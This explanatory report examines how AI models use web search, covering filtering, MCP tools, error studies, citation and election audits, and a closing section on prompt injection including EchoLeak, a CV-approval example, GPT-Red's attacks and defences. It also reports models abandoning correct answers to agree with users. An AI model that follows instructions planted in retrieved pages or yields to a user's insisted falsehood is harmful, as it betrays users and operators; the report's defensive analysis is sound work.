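The average gain is 11 percentage points, and the models used 24% fewer input tokens. Filtering doesn't always save money, though, because the program that Claude writes counts as output, which costs five times as much as input. The total token cost fell for Sonnet 4.6 but rose for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and they cover difficult research tasks, so they provide little evidence about simple lookups such as Shannon's birth date. They do show that unfiltered text made the models' answers worse, presumably because of the irrelevant passages in it.

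The drawback of filtering is that Claude never reads what the program discards. One of Anthropic's sample requests is to find whether Apple or Google has the better P/E ratio (share price divided by earnings per share). If Claude's program kept only lines containing "P/E", it would discard a page that used only the phrase "price-to-earnings ratio". Claude could then report that it found no figure, even though the search had returned one.

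Filtering also affects what the developer sees. The response includes the results of running the program, and each search is labeled with the run that made it. The developer can tell Anthropic to leave out the searches and their results once the program has finished with them. This keeps responses short for applications that don't need the raw material, but the developer then doesn't get the list of pages that the program searched.

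### Platform differences and failed searches

Operators can buy the same Claude model from several companies, and its search may work differently depending on the seller. According to Anthropic's guide, dynamic filtering is available through Anthropic's own interface, Claude Platform on AWS, and the version of Google Cloud's service that Anthropic manages. The version that Google manages offers only basic search. Microsoft's Foundry has filtering if Anthropic hosts the model, but not if Microsoft's Azure cloud does. The guide doesn't list Amazon's Bedrock service among the platforms with Claude's web search.

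Two operators could therefore send the same question to the same model on the same day and give it different text. Anthropic's published test results don't apply to an application that runs on a platform without filtering. Search also varies among Anthropic's own products. In Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents, search is on by default, but operators can't cap the number of searches or get citations.

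Privacy arrangements can have the same effect. Some organizations have a zero data retention agreement, which limits what Anthropic stores. Dynamic filtering isn't eligible for it, so Anthropic's *Server tools* tells these organizations to turn filtering off and have Claude call the search directly. A hospital with such an agreement would get basic search, including the irrelevant text that filtering removes.

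Failed searches are easy to miss. Every web response carries a status code, and 200 means the request succeeded. Anthropic returns 200 even if the search inside the request failed, for instance because the query was too long, the application had made too many requests, or Anthropic had an internal fault. The only sign of the failure is an error in the body of the response, where the search results would normally be. This is reasonable, since the request to the model did succeed and Claude can still write an answer. But if an operator's monitoring checks only status codes, it will count the failed search as a success, and the application may present an answer Claude wrote from its training as one based on a search. Anthropic doesn't charge for searches that end in an error, so an unexpectedly low search bill can be a clue.

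### Tools from outside parties

Besides its own tools and the model provider's, an application can use tools that any company offers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for providing tools to AI applications. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Its main software kits get nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of the current version, which was released on July 28, 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

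The company offering the tools runs a program called an MCP server. The application contains an MCP client that connects to it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, sets out the exchange:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and inputs.
2. The application gives this list to the model, which may choose a tool.
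3. The client sends the tool's name and inputs to the server, such as a tool called "search" and the query "otters".
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the application passes to the model.

Earlier versions required the client and server to open a session first. The July version drops this requirement, so each request carries everything the server needs to process it.

The Model Context Protocol covers only the exchange between the application and the server. According to its overview, it doesn't dictate how the application uses the model or manages the text it receives, so the application may still shorten or filter a result from an outside search tool. If the tool fails, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag, much as Anthropic does with failed searches. This is meant to let the model read the error message, correct its input and try again.

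MCP lets an outside company put text into the prompt through search results and through the tool's description, which the model reads before deciding whether to search. The specification gives the example of two servers that both offer a tool named "search", and recommends that applications add a prefix to tell them apart. In a list of outside servers that work with Claude, Anthropic stated that it did not own, operate or endorse any of them, and that users should connect only to servers they trust.

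The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but doesn't require it. According to OpenAI's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool*, each call waits for approval by default, but developers can turn this off for servers they trust. OpenAI does so in a sample that searches its own public documentation, and advises keeping approvals on when sensitive data is involved.

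One advantage of the arrangement is that the results are easier to inspect. The sample response in Anthropic's *MCP connector* shows the outside server's text in readable form, whereas the text from Claude's own search is encrypted. A disadvantage is that a server can change its tools at any time. OpenAI keeps the list of tools in the model's context and doesn't fetch it again while it is there. In September 2026, Anthropic added a test feature that lets a developer freeze the list, so that later requests use the recorded names and descriptions. Without such a precaution, an outside company could reword the description of its search tool, and the model might search more or less often even if neither the operator nor the model provider changed anything.

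## Where do search-backed answers go wrong, and how often?

After the software decides to search, an answer can still go wrong at four points. Suppose someone asks for the deadline to register to vote.

1. The query is bad. The model searches for "voter registration deadline" and leaves out the state.
2. The source is poor. The query is fine, but the page that comes back gives the dates for the previous election.
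3. The model misreads good evidence. The page lists separate deadlines for registering online and by post, and the model reports the wrong one.
4. The citation doesn't support the sentence. The date is right, but the linked page never mentions it.

The first three produce wrong answers. The fourth can accompany a right answer but leaves the reader no way to check it. All four errors happen without anyone planting false content.

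### Which step fails most often

*Look It Up* sorts wrong answers into the first three types and gives an example of each. Its current version tested four models in August 2026, each with its provider's built-in search and at most two searches per question. The test used 783 questions about facts from before the models' training ended and 288 about facts that had changed since. Two annotators then labeled samples of the wrong answers that followed a search.

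| What failed | Question | Search query | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016? | OKF CEO | Renata Avila | Pavel Richter |
| Source | Who was president of Mozambique in 1996? | Mozambique president in 1996 | Samora Machel | Joaquim Chissano |
| Reading | Where was the latest Summer Olympics held? | Summer Olympics host cities | Tokyo | Paris |

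In the first case, the query omitted the year. In the second, the model relied on a 1975 newspaper article about the country's first president. In the third, it cited a Wikipedia list that includes Paris but picked the host before Paris.

| Model | Older facts: query | Older facts: source | Older facts: reading | Changed facts: query | Changed facts: source | Changed facts: reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
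| GPT-5 mini | 51.4% | 33.6% | 15.0% | 44.6% | 44.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.8% | 27.5% | 14.7% | 39.4% | 47.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5 | 49.8% | 39.5% | 10.7% | 46.6% | 53.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.9% | 23.0% | 17.1% | 43.7% | 40.1% | 16.2% |

*Share of each model's labeled errors.*

Misread evidence is the rarest type of error for every model on both sets. Poor sources matter more when facts have changed, presumably because many web pages still give the old answer.

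The exact percentages are not fully reliable. GPT-5's figures for changed facts add up to 106.8%, so at least one is wrong. The paper also describes labeling 150 wrong answers per model on the older facts, but GPT-5's accuracy of 90.7% would leave only about 73 to label. Because the providers don't reveal everything the model retrieved, the annotators must sometimes have inferred whether a source was poor or the model misread a good one. They agreed with each other well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), but they could have made the same mistaken inferences.

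A second experiment in the paper also suggests that the errors come from the search rather than from how the models read the results. With built-in search, the models got 61% to 71% of the changed facts right. The researcher then replaced it with a simple program that sent each question to Google, had the same model summarize the titles and extracts of the top two results, and gave it that summary to answer from. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. Part of the gain came from searching every time, which the models didn't always do with built-in search. But GPT-5 had skipped the search on only 8% of these questions, so skipped searches can't explain all of its gain of almost 20 points.

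Search also made the models overconfident. For the older facts, the researcher asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1 and compared the ratings with how often the model was right. For GPT-5 mini, the average gap between the two was 0.10 without search and 0.27 with it, even though search made its answers more accurate. Users therefore can't rely on a confident tone to judge whether a search succeeded.

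### How a novel became a song

Bad queries become more likely when one model call hands the search to another. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that searches for itself with a lead model that must search through a separate copy of itself. The copy saw only the task that the lead model wrote, and the lead model saw only the copy's final reply, not the searches or pages behind it.

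The questions asked for the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel Prize winners, countries' economic growth rates, and the launch years of products. Most listed several items, which the lead model could hand over one at a time. The researchers scored each setup as

Acc = (1/*N*) Σ (*c*ᵢ / *M*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of questions, *M*ᵢ is the number of items in question *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the number of those items the model got right. Four correct years out of five score 0.8. One half of the experiment used facts from before the models' training ended, and the other used facts from 2025 and 2026.

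| Setup | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53% | 1% |
| One model searches for itself | 77% | 75% |
| Lead model may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Lead model must delegate | 77% | 66% |

*Average accuracy across four models and four kinds of question.*

Delegation made little difference to accuracy on older facts but lowered it by about ten points on newer ones. Compulsory delegation lowered accuracy in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, topic and period, raised it in 10 and left it unchanged in one. The largest drop was in GPT-5's accuracy on growth rates for 2025, which fell from 89% to 35%. Qwen3, the smallest of the four models, was more accurate with compulsory delegation in six of its eight combinations.

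One of the book questions included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. A song of the same name by the band Lord Huron came out in 2015. The error developed as follows:

1. The lead model, GPT-5, received a list of titles and a request for their release years. Its training ended in September 2024, so it had no knowledge of the novel.
2. It wrote a task for the second model, asking for the release year of "the song 'The Night We Met' by Lord Huron."
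3. The second model carried out this task and correctly returned 2015.
4. The lead model received "2015" and had no search results that might have shown it the novel.

Everything after the second step worked as intended. Someone checking the citation would find a page that confirmed 2015, and could easily conclude that the answer was right unless they noticed that the page was about a song.

The error was partly due to the question, which, as quoted in the paper, asks for the release year "for each of the following" without saying that the titles are books. A person who saw only this title might think of the song too. But GPT-5 received the same lists when it ran its own searches, and it got 91% of the new books right, compared with 60% when it had to delegate and 52% when it could choose between the two. A model that runs its own searches can correct its interpretation if a novel appears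 in the results. It can also use the fact that everything else on the list is a book, which the second model isn't told.

This kind of guess works well for familiar titles. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for new ones. Sometimes the wrong guess persisted despite contrary evidence. In one case, GPT-5 sent a second model a request for the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel. The novel appeared three times in the second model's search results, but that model still returned a guess of 1913, and GPT-5 accepted it.

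Information also gets lost when the second model reports back to the lead model. Websites often block software from opening their pages, and a model that runs its own searches can detect the block and look elsewhere. On questions where this happened, it still got 73% right, compared with 54% when it had to delegate the search. The lead model can also reject a correct reply. For the novel *A Gathering of Shadows*, the second model correctly reported the publication year as 2016, but the lead model replaced it with 2022 from memory.

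Telling the second model to report pages it couldn't open raised GPT-5's score on growth rates from 35% to 44% when it had to delegate, but the score of gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell from 73% to 64%. These were simple lookups on small samples, with only 20 questions about new books. A commercial system that passes sources back with the answer might lose less.

### When the right passage is in the prompt

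Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, found that reading was the main problem, the opposite of what *Look It Up* found. Pandey tested models with between 360 million and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and gave them a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. On questions they couldn't answer unaided, the largest model got 14.6% right with the passage and the smallest got none. Adding the passage also made the largest model lose 42% of the answers it had previously got right.

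Some of the difference comes from what the two studies count. *Look It Up* reports what share of errors came from misreading, while Pandey removed bad queries and poor sources from the experiment, so that nearly every remaining error was a failure to use the passage. The figures can be put on roughly the same footing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 66.2% of the questions about changed facts correctly and got 27.7% wrong after searching. Misreading caused 16.2% of those errors, or 4.5% of all questions. If every correct answer rested on good evidence, the share of good evidence that it misread was

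4.5 / (66.2 + 4.5) ≈ 6%

compared with 85% for Pandey's best model. The gap is therefore real.

Strict scoring explains a little of the low scores. Pandey required the model's output to match the expected answer exactly, apart from details such as capitals and punctuation. For example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" counted as wrong because of the extra words. Accepting such answers would raise the largest model's score only to about 21%. Some passages may also have mentioned the answer without answering the question.

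Most of the difference probably comes from the models. Pandey tested small ones, and the four given these passages had been compressed to run on cheap hardware. When asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, one replied that the peninsula was "a large body of water". Replies like this, with no meaningful connection to the passage, made up 61% of the largest model's failures. In another 24%, the model declined to answer even though the passage contained the answer.

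Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, ran a similar test on larger models, giving each one passages that contained the answers to questions it had got wrong from memory. Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss, with between 31 and 120 billion parameters, got 94% to 97% right. Nemotron 3 Nano got only 73%, though its 30 billion parameters are close to Qwen3.5's 35 billion, so size can't be the only factor. *Look It Up*'s finding seems to hold for the larger models that most commercial products use, but an operator who chooses a very small model to save money shouldn't assume it applies.

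### When an earlier answer was wrong

In a real conversation, the prompt may also contain a wrong answer from an earlier turn. Pagadala and colleagues tested whether searching corrects it. In their main experiment's 6,000 runs, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron each worked on 100 difficult questions using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each search returned five results with short previews, and the model could open any of them. Each run lasted up to 20 rounds.

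Before the model searched, its context contained no hint, a wrong hint or a correct one. The hint came from either the user or the model's own earlier turn, in words such as "My best guess without searching is X, but I'm not sure." The wrong hint was usually an answer the same model had given without searching.

| Model | Hint | Correct answers | Repeated the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | None | 29% | 2% |
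| Qwen3.5 | Wrong | 26% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 | Correct | 46% | 2% |
| Nemotron | None | 13% | 3% |
| Nemotron | Wrong | 19% | 21% |
| Nemotron | Correct | 34% | 1% |

The wrong hint made both models much more likely to give the hinted answer, but it didn't clearly make them less accurate overall. Nemotron was right slightly more often with the hint than without it. Because the questions were so hard, the hinted answer seems mostly to have replaced other wrong answers.

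The two models went wrong in different ways. When Nemotron repeated the hint, its searches had never found the page with the answer. When Qwen3.5 repeated it, the page was among its search results in eight cases out of ten, but the model opened it in only three. Finding the page but not opening it is an error that falls between relying on a poor source and misreading a good one. Returning 20 results per search instead of five increased how often the models found the right documents by 8.6 percentage points, but it raised accuracy by only half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

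The researchers then intervened directly, on a smaller set of 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron.

| Change | Effect on Qwen3.5's accuracy | Effect on Nemotron's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right page placed first in the first search's results | +22 points | +10 points |
| Passage with the answer placed in the prompt | +57 points | +26 points |

*Compared with the same model searching unaided. The +10 is within the range that chance could produce.*

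Even with the right page at the top of the list, the models opened a source containing the decisive passage in fewer than half of the runs. With the passage placed directly in the prompt, Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs. Nemotron did worse because in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it reached the limit and returned nothing, although the answer had been in its prompt from the start. It was right in 21 of the 26 runs where it produced an answer that the scoring software could read.

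The tone of the hint matters too. In a separate experiment with no searching, the models received passages containing the correct answer, but the user insisted on a wrong one: "I'm certain the answer is X. Please confirm it." Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 40% and gpt-oss's from 95% to 82%, while Qwen3.5 and Gemma lost less than four points each. When Nemotron lost a correct answer, it usually agreed with the user, whereas gpt-oss more often declined to answer. So the user can introduce an error even when the search and the source are both good.

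### Citations that don't support the answer

Early AI search tools often failed to identify sources. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight of them excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. According to Fortune (2025), the tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong. Perplexity's error rate was 37% and Grok 3's was 94%.

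Two larger studies in 2026 applied a stricter test to Google's AI Overviews by checking whether the cited pages support what the Overviews say. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April, and an Overview appeared for 13.7% of them. They split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and used software to compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and didn't address another 7.0%, which makes 11.0% unsupported after rounding.

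The AI company Oumi found a much higher rate. At the request of the *New York Times*, it ran questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, through Google in late 2025 and again in early 2026. In the later round, 91% of the Overviews gave the right answer, but the cited sources supported only 67% of the claims. 39% of the Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

The two studies define support differently. Xu and colleagues searched the main text of each cited page, while Oumi checked only the extract that Google's link highlights, along with the page's title and address. If the supporting sentence was elsewhere in the main text, Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported and Oumi wouldn't. Oumi assumed that Google's model had read only the material it checked, but acknowledges that the model may have read more. Oumi's figure may be closer to what readers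 find if they click the link and look only at the highlighted text, while Xu and colleagues' figure may be closer for those who read the whole page.

Their questions also differ. Oumi analyzed 4,326 searches, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model had failed, so they are harder than what people usually type into Google.

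Google said the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder. Its spokesperson argued that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect real searches. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three points on a corrected version that Google made itself. That reply addresses the wrong answers more directly than the mismatch with real searches. Oumi sells tools for building models like the one it used as a checker, so it benefits from showing that such checks are needed. It tested its checker by hand, but describes only a small sample that included 25 accurate Overviews.

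Oumi's comparison over time is harder to dismiss, because it used the same method in both rounds. Between the rounds, Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that readers couldn't fully verify from the links also rose, from 37% to 56%. Accuracy can therefore improve while citations get worse. Xu and colleagues found that Overviews cited sites that were more credible on average than the ordinary results on the same page. But claims citing credible sites were about as likely to be unsupported as other claims, so choosing better sites wouldn't by itself fix the citations.

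### News and voting

The largest test of news answers relied on journalists instead of software. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had staff at 22 media organizations in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that they used the free consumer versions and assessed 2,709 responses. (The broadcasters' own page says more than 3,000.)

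EBU (2025) reported that October that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, which the study's toolkit defines as something that could materially mislead the user. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Including minor problems, 81% had some kind of issue. Many of the answers with significant issues had accurate facts but faulty sourcing, so a headline saying that AI gets the news wrong "nearly half" the time would be misleading.

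Gemini accounts for much of the total, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. The EBU and BBC report sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants. There were signs of progress since an earlier BBC study, from February 2025, which found significant issues in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news. ASIS International gives the comparable figure from the later study as 37%.

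Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested the information chatbots give voters. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's search features. The project used Google's autocomplete suggestions word for word as questions, and had collected 151,872 answers on 63 close races by late October.

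In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Error rates varied more by product than by question. Claude was wrong or outdated on a third of voting questions, Copilot on a quarter and ChatGPT on a tenth. In one example from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude told voters in a Michigan district that they had longer to register than they did.

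Anthropic objected to how the test was run. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, where the company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it found comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI also disputed some of the findings. Anthropic's objection is plausible because a developer's request and a consumer app can give the same model different instructions and tools. But if the nonprofit is right about the website, the choice of interface doesn't explain the errors.

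In Spanish, the chatbots refused, returned an error or gave no answer for 32% of the voting questions, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The rate of wrong answers doesn't include these failures, so a product could lower that rate by answering less often.

In a harder test, the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots to list every race and candidate for addresses in every US county, and analyzed more than 3,000 of the resulting guides (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't taking place. For an address in Wyoming, Claude listed local politicians as candidates for federal office. Many errors came from websites that were themselves wrong and appeared to have been produced with AI. This problem of poor sources may grow, since one model's mistakes can end up in the sources another model uses. ChatGPT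 and Claude made errors even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged for reliable election data from outside partners.

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. That share is higher than the October study's, but it includes incomplete answers that may contain nothing false, so the difference isn't evidence that chatbots halved their errors in a month.

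### Why the rates can't be compared

The audits produce rates from 9% to 45%, and none of them is *the* error rate of search-backed answers.

| Audit | What it counted | Questions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | Answers with at least one significant issue | News | 45% |
| Oumi | Claims not supported by the cited extract | Hard factual questions | 33% |
| Gardner | Answers wrong or outdated on a stated fact | How to vote | 13.9% |
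| Xu and colleagues | Claims not supported by the cited page | Trending searches | 11% |
| Oumi | Answers that got the question wrong | Hard factual questions | 9% |

The most important difference is whether an audit counts answers or claims. The Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected contained roughly 13 claims each. If a share *q* of claims is unsupported and errors strike at random, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one is

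*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 0.11 and *n* = 13, the same Overviews would have an error rate of 11% counted by claim and 78% counted by answer. Real errors probably cluster in particular answers, so 78% is likely too high. In Oumi's data, for instance, 44% of correct Overviews were fully supported even though a third of all claims weren't. But an error rate per claim will nearly always be lower than one per answer.

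The studies also define errors differently. An answer that gives the right facts but credits the wrong newspaper fails the broadcasters' test, passes Oumi's test of correctness, and may fail Oumi's test of support. The questions range from popular searches to ones chosen because models had failed them. The studies tested different product versions at different times, and a model released between tests can change the result, as it did for AI Overviews.

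The same product may give different users different answers on the same day. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that MIT researchers found that election answers can vary by user, though they said it was too early for definitive conclusions about accuracy or systematic bias. An audit that asks each question once from a fresh account may miss what a long-time user sees.

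Comparisons within a single audit are safer because the questions and the definition of an error stay the same. Readers can reasonably conclude that Gemini had worse sourcing than its rivals in 2025, or that ChatGPT made fewer voting errors than Claude in the October test. But the table doesn't show that AI is three times as reliable about elections as about the news, because those figures come from different audits.

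Most of these audits also leave out what people would have found without AI. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine "would be ecstatic." A voter who searches for a registration deadline can also land on an old page and misread it. Without knowing how often that happens, nobody can say whether a rate of 13.9% makes voters better or worse informed.

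## What happens when a retrieved page is written to mislead or instruct the model?

The errors described so far can happen without anyone intending them, but someone can also write a web page to change what a model says or does.

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a certain electric heater is safe. The seller could publish a page that falsely claims the heater passed a fire test, hoping the model will repeat the claim. The seller could also add text that tells the model to recommend the heater. If the model treats that text as an instruction, the seller has carried out a *prompt injection*.

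Misleading claims and hidden instructions call for different remedies. When a model repeats the fire-test claim, it is reporting what the page says, as it normally does, and software that scans for hidden instructions will find none. When it follows the seller's instructions, it is no longer serving the user. If it can also send email or spend money, the seller may be able to trigger those actions as well as a recommendation.

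### False claims written for models to repeat

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated false narratives from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of their responses. According to Meduza (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, had concluded a month earlier that the network was probably aimed more at AI systems than at human readers. Targeting AI systems in this way is called "LLM grooming".

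NewsGuard asked about subjects on which the network had published falsehoods, so its result doesn't mean that a third of ordinary news answers contain propaganda. The American Sunlight Project's finding is about what the network was trying to do, not how well it worked.

A planted claim is most likely to mislead the model when nobody else has written about the subject. A search for an invented scandal about a president will also return reputable reports that contradict it, but if the scandal is about the mayor of a small town, the false page may be the only match. Copies make this worse, because the model may treat the same story on five sites as five sources even though it has one author.

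Planted text can reach an answer through search results or through the model's training data, and the fix depends on the route. An operator can immediately block a site from search results. A claim the model learned in training remains until the model provider removes it through further training, and it can appear in answers that involved no search. NewsGuard described the Pravda network as targeting the data that chatbots retrieve, which is the easier problem to fix. Even so, the software has no fault to patch, and although operators can block the network's known addresses, its owners can register new ones.

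### Why a model can mistake a page for an instruction

Programmers solved a similar problem with databases. A library's website might take an author's name from a visitor and insert it into a command for the catalog. If the programmer was careless, a visitor can type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. This is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. Programmers prevent it by sending the command with a blank for the name, and sending the name separately. The database then treats whatever fills the blank as a name, even if it reads like a command.

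David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that language models have no such blank. (The author is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, or NCSC, which published the article in December 2025.) A model generates text by repeatedly estimating

*p*(*t*ₙ₊₁ | *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

which is the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. The operator's instructions, the user's question and the seller's web page are all somewhere in *t*₁ to *t*ₙ. Nothing in the calculation reserves the power to give orders for some of those tokens and denies it to the rest.

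The labels that identify a system prompt, a user's message or a tool result also reach the model as tokens, so they can't guarantee that it will keep instructions separate from data. A database can enforce that separation whatever a visitor types. Model providers train their models to give the labels weight, so an instruction in a web page is much less likely to succeed than the same instruction in a system prompt, but it still can.

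A provider cannot simply train a model to ignore every instruction it retrieves, because a user may ask for help following the assembly steps on a manufacturer's page. Whether the model should act on a retrieved instruction depends on what the user wants, which the model has to infer.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) gave an early account of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves text where an application will retrieve it and never talks to the model. The researchers' test systems included a mock search engine that used GPT-4, and they also showed that planted text could sabotage search results.

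Such an attack does not necessarily require great skill. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in one of them telling the model to approve it. The candidate's only access to the recruiter's system is through the job application.

### The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot

One of the best-documented flaws of this kind in a commercial product involved email instead of a web page. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organization's files and messages. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could send an email that made Copilot leak this data, and they named the flaw EchoLeak.

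The attack was possible because text from an outsider could enter the same prompt as the organization's private material, and the model could follow that text as an instruction. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an attacker could have stolen sensitive data by sending an email, with no action by the recipient. The researchers called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists no exploitation as of June 14, 2025.

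Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* dates the fix to May 2025 and gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft published its advisory in June and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Aim had reported the flaw in January, so customers were exposed for about four months to a problem they didn't know about and could not have fixed.

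Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, argues that the same weakness appears whenever a system has access to private data, exposure to text from attackers, and a way to send data out. The pumpkin pie assistant reads untrusted pages but has little data worth stealing. A company assistant that reads internal files already meets the first condition. Adding web search can supply the other two, because retrieved pages may contain an attacker's text and requesting a page sends information to whoever runs its server.

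Agents that use a browser are even more exposed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that clicks and types in the user's browser, with access to the same data as the user. OpenAI says this makes the agent more useful but also a more valuable target.

### Making injections less likely to work

One defence is to mark retrieved text as untrusted. The software puts tags around each page and adds a note that nothing between them is an instruction, which takes only a few extra tokens. According to David C, Microsoft found that marking techniques make injection harder. Whoever assembles the prompt can apply them, which means the operator for a client-side search and Anthropic for Claude's server-side search. The tags are still only tokens, so a model may disregard them.

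Model providers can also train models to rank instructions by source, with the operator above the user and both above a web page. Operators can't train a commercial model this way themselves, but they benefit when the provider does. The training requires computing power and example attacks, and too much of it may make a model refuse to follow instructions in a harmless manual.

OpenAI now generates many of those attacks automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a model that attacks the company's other models so that it can fix their weaknesses before release. The attacker and the defending models train against each other, and both improve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In one test it got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to change prices and cancel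 other customers' orders. That attack could do harm without leaking confidential data, so Willison's three conditions cover data theft but not every kind of injection. Training against GPT-Red should help models resist similar attacks, but it offers less assurance against kinds of attack that GPT-Red didn't produce.

Another defence is to screen text before the model acts on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the safety and abilities of Claude Fable 5.1, describes "probes" that inspect tool results and flag anything resembling an injected instruction. Some of Anthropic's products add a classifier that examines Claude's tool calls before they run and blocks dangerous ones, so an attack has to get past both checks.

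An operator can also build or buy a screen, but only for text that the operator can read before the model does. Each check adds some delay and expense, and pages that discuss injections without containing one, such as security articles, are likely to trigger false alarms. David C warns against filters based on lists of forbidden phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. He also advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

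Restricting a search to approved sites is the only one of these defences that also works against planted claims, though it also excludes good pages on other sites. Approved sites can still carry misleading text or instructions, because a reputable site may publish readers' comments or product reviews without checking them, and an intruder may alter its pages. A list of approved web domains would not have stopped EchoLeak, which arrived by email.

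### What the 2026 tests found

Anthropic's September tests of Fable 5.1, the model before Fable 5.2, show how much the results depend on the attacker. In one test, the security company Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, chosen because they had worked on several models. In others, an automated attacker called Shade trained on the test scenarios and then made 200 attempts at each. The browsing test used attacks that testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

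| Test | Scenarios | Success without injection screening | Success with injection screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from public competitions | 37 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Coding, original Shade attacker | 40 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 40 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 14 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing the web | 110 | 2.64% | 0% |

*Share of attempts that succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1. In the browsing test, the last column also includes the check on outgoing actions.*

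A test result can reverse when only the attacker changes. On the coding scenarios, the original Shade attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5, and the stronger one succeeded in 90.93%. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a stress test, not a forecast, because a real attacker usually can't practice on the target and risks detection by trying 200 times. That is a fair point about the 90.93%, but the 2.68% measures only how Opus 5 fared against the original attacker, so it doesn't establish how safe the model was.

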